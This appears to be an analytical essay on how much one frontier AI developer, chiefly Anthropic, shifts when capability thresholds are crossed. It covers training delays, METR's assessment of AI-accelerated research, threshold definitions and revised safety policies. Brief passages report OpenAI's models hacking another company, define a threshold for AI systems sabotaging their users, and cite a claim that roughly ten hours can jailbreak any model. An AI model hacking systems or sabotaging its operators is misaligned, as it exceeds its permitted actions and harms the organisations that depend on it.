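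The delay probably did little to slow research at Anthropic, whose staff were using the model throughout. It may have slowed followers that rely on distillation, but every rival also learned from the announcement what was possible. Nobody knows how much faster rivals would have moved if Anthropic had released the model in February. Anthropic's motives are also uncertain. thezvi credits the company with making real sacrifices but thinks other considerations compelled its decision in several of the cases Amodei lists.

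### The pretraining delay of November 2026

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In his second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that Anthropic had acted on this by moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment are not good enough by January.

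A securities filing of 26 October, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. The stated reason, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, was to protect weights and intellectual property. The filing also warned that pauses could leave the company behind its competitors. That warning concerns Anthropic's competitive position, and would be true even if the delay had no effect on when AI reaches the next threshold.

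Much of Anthropic's work continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, from a note to the essay, that the company's smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold, so it is currently delaying both training and release.

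Two other measures could outlast the six weeks. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves reduce its contribution to capability progress for as long as they last. Anthropic has also barred staff from using any new model that advances the frontier to do capability research in the first 14 days after it is trained. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, that rule could delay each new generation of models by up to two weeks.

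Rivals have not announced matching delays. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google must have trained most or all of them before it could have known of Anthropic's decision, so the releases show that frontier development continued, but not how Google reacted. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but set no number or timetable. OpenAI had paused some training earlier in the year, after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because OpenAI was responding to its own incident, that pause isn't evidence that one company's restraint leads another to hold back.

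OpenAI did follow Anthropic on a less demanding measure. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment, although thezvi thinks neither company has fully kept it. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on this kind of imitation. He writes that it works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If so, a company that gives up part of its lead would lose some but not all of its influence.

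Investors' reactions could affect whether other developers also delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors did not obviously punish the delay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, and the effect of those purchases can't be separated from the effect of the delay.

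Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. The filing is some evidence against this, because false statements to investors carry legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that something moved. But the filing does not show how firm the November date was. Evaluators working inside the company, as METR's did from August to October, could confirm such dates in future.

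People also disagree about what the delay shows about Anthropic's intentions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes the filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Postponing one training run is consistent with that position.

The delay's effect on the field is not yet known and may be too small to measure. In the pooled model, a developer with a quarter of the field's inputs delays a threshold by a week and a half if it stops all work for six weeks. Anthropic stopped only one activity. If the postponed run accounts for a third of what such a developer contributes, the delay falls to three or four days, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores, which covers several months of progress. A change in a rival's training schedule would be much easier to detect and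 would matter more.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, and it could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its instructions. Dario Amodei helped lead the project, which Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) calls the seeds of ChatGPT.

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, other companies took most of a year or longer to announce language models as large. Huawei announced one with about 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced one with 178 billion in August. But DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion, by the end of 2020 and kept it private until December 2021. DeepMind was therefore about seven months behind OpenAI, although its announcement came 19 months after OpenAI's.

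The argument that the field was already headed toward a model of GPT-3's size rests on how fast models had been growing. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in October 2018, and Turing-NLG had 17 billion 16 months later. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared in about November 2020, so OpenAI was about six months early. This estimate relies on only two models, and the number of parameters is a rough guide to ability. OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out between BERT and Turing-NLG, may also have encouraged that growth.

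GPT-3 may have mattered more because somebody had to be the first to pay for a very large experiment with an uncertain result. Once OpenAI showed that a bigger model of a familiar design gained useful new abilities, the next company took less of a risk. DeepMind trained Gopher after GPT-3 came out, so its seven-month lag doesn't show when DeepMind would have built such a model without OpenAI's example. GPT-3 also led to a new competitor when Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on it left to found Anthropic.

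### ChatGPT

ChatGPT added much less to what AI could do. OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training in early 2022, and several other developers had similar systems. Google had announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021, DeepMind had described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, and Anthropic had Claude. OpenAI was the first to offer a good chatbot free to everyone.

The industry reacted quickly to ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red" within weeks, opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. xAI, the French company Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all founded in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next. If ChatGPT had failed, some of today's closest followers might have started later or not at all.

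Some of this would have happened anyway. GPT-4 already existed, and OpenAI was preparing to release it. The investment fund behind DeepSeek had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic released Claude three and a half months after ChatGPT, which gives a rough idea of how soon another company might have offered the public something similar, though ChatGPT may have sped up Claude's release.

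A product similar to ChatGPT might also have had less effect. Meta opened a chatbot to the American public in August 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, opened one in September, but neither set off a rush of investment. Investors and rivals changed what they did only when a chatbot was good enough and easy enough to use.

How much ChatGPT moved later thresholds depends on whether the money sped up progress or only brought the same spending forward. If ChatGPT raised the growth of training computation from threefold to 4.1-fold a year for three years, the field would have ended that period about ten months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If ChatGPT only started the same rush three and a half months sooner, it brought later thresholds forward by at most three and a half months.

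Past training runs give some support to the smaller figure. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, and this growth began long before ChatGPT. But growth at that rate becomes harder to pay for every year. At 4.1-fold a year, the computation in a leading run grows 69-fold in three years, and investors might have stopped funding such runs without a product that millions of people used.

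## How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

Someone has to judge from tests, surveys and forecasts whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so the date of the crossing is less certain than the date of a release or the start of a training run. The company that trained the model usually makes this judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision.

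### Tests during and after training

A developer can test a model during training by saving a copy, called a checkpoint, and giving the copy tasks. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability by letting it reason at length, giving it tools or taking the best of several attempts. If they don't, a dangerous model can look safe. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its recent tests had left out basic techniques of this kind (Anthropic, 2026).

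Testing is slow, so developers need a rule for when to repeat it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, OpenAI's increase takes 3.8 months, Anthropic's 7.6 and Google DeepMind's 9.8. Effective compute grows faster within a single training run. In a four-month run on a fixed number of chips, the last fourfold increase takes the final three months, and the one before it takes about three weeks.

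A model could still become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed for a safety margin. A model that just avoided setting off the warning was supposed to need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. The next test would come after a fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 to spare, or a little over two months if effective compute grew ninefold a year.

The margin depended on predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and Anthropic found that it could not predict this with confidence using its techniques. For one type of risk, it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but the experiments on sudden gains show that they do not always do so. The October 2024 revision also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because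 Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work.

The version of the policy in force since July 2026 relies more on judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic concludes that a model only its staff can use poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

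### Arguing that a model is still below the threshold

The easiest way to show that a model is below a threshold is to find a necessary part of the dangerous task that it can't do. For example, if a model fails at programming tasks that any junior researcher could finish, it can't replace a company's research staff. Once the model can do those tasks, the developer loses this evidence that the model is below the threshold, but it still hasn't shown that the model can do the whole job.

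In early 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its current policy has no separate threshold for entry-level work.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was low, and found that the evidence, which included a staff survey, did not adequately support it. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic kept its rating at low in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less sure than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

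Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude does. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. The remaining work may be much harder to automate, so the 26% share doesn't mean the company is a quarter of the way to replacing its researchers.

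*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that a policy built on flexibility and "strong argument" ultimately depends on the public trusting the company. Fixed tests would be easier to check, but the ones Anthropic used for automated research stopped being informative within months. The drawback of flexibility is that two companies with equally capable models can reach different conclusions about the same threshold.

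### What the companies count as a crossing

Anthropic's thresholds measure different kinds of things. One covers new chemical and biological weapons that could do harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need. Another covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations that use them. It depends on a system's abilities, how much people rely on it, and what it has access to, so a company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without any further training.

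For automated AI research, the three companies use similar ideas but different standards. The table gives Anthropic's July 2026 wording and the wording in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks. A company crosses its threshold if it meets either test.

| Company | Test of ability | Test of speed | Comparison period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the baseline rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation | Fastest extended progress without significant help from AI |
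| OpenAI (Critical level) | An AI agent that is better than human research scientists | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the earlier rate | 2020–2024 |

OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for models that help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. But if all three companies tripled their pace of progress, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could report crossing their speed thresholds while OpenAI would still be below its Critical level, only because their definitions differ.

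### Twice the baseline rate

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of baseline progress into one. In its example, the baseline is the ninefold yearly growth in effective compute described earlier, which combines threefold gains in computation and in algorithms. A company that doubled this rate would achieve about 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year.

Doubling the overall rate would mean fitting two years of growth into one, so the yearly multiplier would have to rise from 9 to 81 (9 × 9). A multiplier of 18 would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate (ln 18 / ln 9). If training computation kept tripling every year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast as before.

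Making researchers twice as productive is therefore not enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because an earlier version of the threshold could be read as referring to productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a best guess that AI sped up staff's work by about 1.55 times, well below the fourfold gain in the title. Even when researchers produce much more, progress can speed up only modestly, because they still have to wait for experiments and share a limited number of chips.

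Whether a developer's rate of progress appears to have doubled depends on the baseline as well as on the measurement of current progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A company that compared its current rate with its rate before reasoning models could therefore find that the rate had doubled even if AI had contributed nothing to its research. Anthropic guards against this by requiring the new rate to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without that help. It also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase and that the trend looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

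The company must "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can act before the evidence is complete. If the rate of progress doubled from 14 index points a year to 28, a model's score would take more than five months to exceed the old trend by the width of the uncertainty interval around Claude Fable 5's score. Confirming the change with several models would take even longer. Acting on a forecast avoids that delay, but outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a test result.

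### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, internal analyses and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

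METR concluded that, on tasks where testers can define success clearly, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed among themselves and remained uncertain.

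The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the ninefold example, that speedup would mean 65-fold growth a year, with an interval of 27-fold to about 470-fold. The 81-fold threshold is well inside that interval.

METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster, so in the ninefold example, algorithms and data would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast as before to produce the measured increase. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought that other causes had also played a large part in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff who used the most capable unreleased model estimated on average that it made them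 about 12 times as productive. This estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and was double what staff had estimated with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. The estimates may be far too high, but even if they are right, overall progress might only be twice as fast.

METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently and because the index sometimes understates real-world effects. It could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling could be Anthropic catching up with its potential.

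Outsiders can't weigh most of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said in defense of the redactions that the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a road map" for going faster. If the details would help rivals go faster, Anthropic knows things they have not yet worked out, and its research could affect when a threshold is reached more than the short lags between companies suggest. But a company has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret even when rivals are close to finding them.

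METR staff also compared the results with Anthropic's policy. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Anthropic's public position on how much AI speeds up its research changed within three months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster by August, though Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

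*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes METR's review of the public and private versions of the August report. METR calculated from figures in the private version that the rate of progress was 1.97 times the baseline, so a year of work would fall 11 days short of two years of baseline progress. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. No existing measurement of AI progress could reliably distinguish a rate of 1.97 from 2.

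In a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In another filing on 2 November, it added that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

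A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card covered only that model, while the filing covered the company's whole research programme. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, so the company crossed the threshold only on the test of speed.

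The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of the redactions. The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic expects its research to accelerate, but it doesn't show when any model gained a new ability. A historian who used 10 November as the crossing date would be recording when the company made a decision about its own forecast.

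### The grey zone

Companies can also respond to a threshold before they know whether a model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological weapons, which it had not needed for any earlier model. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that making something like COVID with the model's help "might be possible". Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give a novice that much help, but it switched the safeguards on because it could no longer rule the risk out.

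At some levels of ability, a company can neither rule out that a model poses a danger nor demonstrate that it does. OpenAI was in this position in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model met that threshold. It was in this position again in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking.

A company's caution affects when it announces a crossing. Suppose that effective compute grows ninefold a year and the grey zone covers a factor of two, so that a model line takes 3.8 months to pass through it. Company A announces a crossing as soon as it enters the zone, and company B waits until it has proof. If B is two months ahead, A still announces 1.8 months before B. Someone comparing the announcements would conclude that A was the leader and might call its contribution pivotal, although A announced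 first only because it was more cautious.

Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic split its threshold for automated research in two in March 2025 and revised the one for new biological weapons in May 2026. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level of danger, including tests for warning signs, before training a model that needed the stronger safeguards. Obsolete found that when Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy defined the next level in general terms but lacked the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The dates announced for crossing a threshold may not refer to the same ability if the policy changed between them.

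### Whether anyone can tell who crossed first

Measurement error can be as large as the gap between the top companies, which is two or three months on Epoch AI's index. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that misjudges its effective compute by a factor of two will misjudge the date it crosses a threshold by 3.8 months (ln 2 / ln 9 of a year).

Comparing two developers makes this worse, because each estimate has its own error. If both estimates are typically off by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the estimated gap between the developers' dates is typically off by 5.4 months. The true leader would then appear to be ahead only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With errors the size of those in Epoch AI's index, the figure rises to about 85%. But that index measures general ability, and estimates of a particular dangerous ability are likely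 to be less precise.

Some errors don't affect the order in which companies cross the threshold. If every company uses the same test and the test is too hard, their crossing dates all come out late by a similar amount. The harmful errors affect one company more than another, such as weaker elicitation, a different definition or a different attitude to the grey zone. A joint evaluator that tested every company's models in the same way could remove many of these errors.

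Faster progress doesn't necessarily make the order easier to determine either. At 81-fold growth a year, a factor-of-two error shrinks to 1.9 months, but if the leader still has 58% more effective compute than its rival, its lead also shrinks, to about five weeks.

Even if nobody can identify which developer was first, each may have affected when the threshold was crossed. Suppose there are only two developers, working independently, and one measures 2.5 months ahead with the 5.4-month error above. Suppose also that nobody had any earlier reason to expect a particular gap. Removing the apparent leader would then delay the threshold by an expected 3.6 months. Removing the apparent follower would delay it by an expected 1.1 months, because there is a 32% chance that the follower is actually ahead. Both figures would be lower if there were more rivals or good reason to believe that gaps are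 usually short.

Anthropic's test of speed compares a company with its own past. A company could cross the threshold by doubling its improvement from 5 index points a year to 10, while a rival that has always improved by 14 points a year may be far ahead and never cross it. Anthropic's announcement therefore doesn't show that it was the first company to reach a given level of automated research, or that the level would have come later without Anthropic.

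### A practical test

Four estimates can largely settle whether a developer is pivotal for a particular threshold: how far the developer is from the threshold, how large the error in that distance is, when the nearest rival would get there, and how much the rival depends on the developer's work. It helps to express all four in months.

Suppose a developer needs three times its current effective compute to reach a threshold. If its effective compute grows ninefold a year, that takes six months, and a factor-of-two error in the compute estimate would shift the date by 3.8 months. Its nearest rival is 2.5 months behind and would reach the threshold in 8.5 months. If the developer stops today and the rival works independently, the threshold is reached 2.5 months later than it would have been. If half the rival's progress comes from the developer's ideas and models, and the rival can't get them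 elsewhere, it needs 17 months and the delay is 11 months.

The rival's dependence affects the delay more than the measurement error does here. If both developers were really 3.8 months closer to the threshold than the tests showed, the rival would reach it in 4.7 months by itself and in 9.4 months at half speed. The delay would still be 2.5 months for an independent rival and about 7 months for a dependent one. So improving the tests would help less than finding out what rivals learn from each other.

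Two real cases show how much of the necessary evidence is public.

| | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, early 2026 | Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | None, if the threshold is what the model could already do in February | Little or none by Anthropic's own forecast |
| Measurement error | Too large to separate it from GPT-5.5 on expert hacking tasks | 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate on the main public measure |
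| Nearest rival's date | April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | Unknown |
| Rivals' dependence | Probably low for OpenAI, which had no public access to the model | Unknown |

The entries for hacking fit the earlier estimate that Anthropic's absence would cause a delay of about two months at most. Nobody outside the companies can make a comparable estimate for automated research. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but it has not published its rate of progress in the form that Anthropic's threshold requires. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, so the company may be closer to its goal than that date suggests.

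METR could estimate the rival's date by repeating its assessment at OpenAI and Google with the same index and comparison period. To estimate dependence, evaluators would need to know which methods behind Anthropic's acceleration its rivals already use. An evaluator with access to several companies could compare their methods in confidence and publish only how much they overlap.

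## Judgements of experts and companies about one developer's weight

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much rival developers depend on one another, but people still have to decide whether to work for one of them, and the companies have to decide whether to promise a pause. Some people have therefore made numerical estimates of the effect of one developer's exit, and several companies have safety policies with rules that depend on what their rivals do.

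### Estimates of what an exit would do

The largest estimate comes from an online debate about whether Anthropic should stop unilaterally. One participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, AI that matches people across the board would arrive five to ten years later. In this participant's view, everyone else was not serious about that goal, was following the three leaders or was pursuing a dead end. For example, many researchers had been experimenting with reasoning models, but they put large resources into them only after OpenAI released o1. Another participant thought individuals could matter as much as companies, and doubted that someone else would have pursued the idea behind OpenAI's first GPT model a month later if the researcher Alec Radford had not.

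The first estimate depends on how fast the remaining developers would progress alone. If the three leaders are two years from a threshold and the others are six months behind them, the others have two and a half years of progress to make at the leaders' pace. If they kept up that pace alone, the delay would be six months, and at half the pace it would be three years. For a delay of five years, they would have to progress at 36% of the leaders' pace, and for ten years, at 21%.

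Meta's and Moonshot's short lags on Epoch AI's index count against the claim that nobody else was serious, though both companies may still have been following, since they could learn from the leaders throughout. But they could also buy the three companies' chips and hire their staff, so a fifth of the old pace looks too low.

In 2023 a critic made a smaller estimate for Anthropic alone, guessing that the company's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months over the previous nine months. The critic thought that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a competitor, and that each company's new features pushed the other to respond. The critic considered the estimate a minimum, since earlier products attract money and talent that speed up later development.

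Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of AI companies' safety policies and later joined Anthropic, disagreed. He argued that releasing a product some months earlier does not make the most powerful AI arrive earlier by the same number of months. Research continues while a company holds a product back, and the developers active before ChatGPT already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4. GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much whenever ChatGPT came out. An earlier release also drew policymakers' attention earlier, which could slow AI down later. Karnofsky thought the truth lay somewhere between this argument and the critic's.

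After ChatGPT came out, Karnofsky was less worried than in mid-2022 that another careful company at the frontier would speed up the race. He thought it would add less because its rivals would feel competitive pressure whatever it did, but he remained ambivalent. In the earlier model of separate races, each additional developer also makes less difference. If each would need two years on average, a second developer brings the first arrival forward by 12 months, a fourth by two months and a sixth by about three and a half weeks. That calculation treats developers as equal and independent, so it is little help in judging a company whose ideas the others rely on.

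### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If staff followed this advice, the direct effect on the date of a threshold would probably be small. If a company does a quarter of the field's work and loses 5% of its researchers without replacing them, the field loses 1.25% of its work. In the pooled model at *p* = 1, that delays a threshold two years away by about nine days. Many of the people most likely to leave work on safeguards, so the loss to capability research would be even smaller.

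Departures could matter more through how the company behaves afterwards. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already given such people a reason to stay: safety policies work mostly because employees take them seriously. He thinks Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, better than they would have without its policy. That took sustained work by many teams with other priorities. But a critic commenting on his post guessed that about ten hours' effort could still jailbreak basically any model, a small obstacle to somebody serious about building a biological weapon.

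Staff can also influence rival companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. People who refuse to work for any frontier company give up this influence, though resigning publicly may also influence companies.

More than 1,100 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that both companies then announced. OpenAI's models had also just hacked another company, so the letter's effect is uncertain. If the letter contributed to the pauses, staff who stayed may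 have delayed progress by more than the nine days in the example.

### How good the forecasts have been

The accuracy of past AI forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust expert judgement about dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

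Forecasts of more distant milestones leave more room for error. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Some company leaders expect AI of roughly this kind within a few years.

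A three-month delay can matter even when forecasts differ by decades, because most of that uncertainty concerns things that would be the same with or without one developer. Suppose a forecaster's possible dates for a threshold follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. A three-month delay moves the whole curve later, so the chance that AI reaches the threshold by the original middle date falls from 50% to 49%. With a standard deviation of two years, it falls to 45%. If a law limiting AI took effect on that date, the delay would raise the chance that the law came first by one to five percentage points. Safety researchers would also get three more months, whichever year the threshold came.

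Nobody could detect such a delay by comparing the actual date with a forecast. Todd could score his forecasts because the events had happened, but no one will observe the world in which Anthropic never existed. Researchers can still test some of the reasons behind an estimate. Someone who thinks the field depends on three companies should expect other companies to fall behind when the leaders keep a method secret, and could record that prediction in advance.

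### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Companies' safety policies also contain judgements about replaceability. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, implied that the company would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

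Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

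This argument combines two claims. The first is that rivals would soon reach the same abilities anyway. The short lags between American companies support this. The second is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. If the second claim is wrong, a pause by Anthropic that didn't delay these abilities would at least do no harm, and it might leave one fewer company with a dangerous model.

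Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave reasons that depend less on rivals. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models crossed the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could happen within two years. He saw no way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years. Because finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below it, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

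Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic had switched on stronger biological safeguards as a precaution, but more than nine months and a randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused as soon as it could not rule out a danger might wait a long time before it could convince others that the danger was real. He expected that in the politics of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

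Some people model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would prefer that everyone slowed down, but each does better by continuing whatever the others do. Karnofsky rejected this model because he thought some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The leading companies' positions have since moved closer to the model. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies further behind may still prefer to race.

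The old promise had always had exceptions. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) trace how they grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

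Even so, many people had relied on the promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but thinks the change made later coordination harder between companies and with governments. That could do considerable harm, because a promise to pause affects rivals only if they believe it.

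### What Anthropic now requires of itself

A competitor clause is a rule in a company's safety policy that depends on what rival developers have done or will do. Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026 contains three. The two that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the threshold for automated research.

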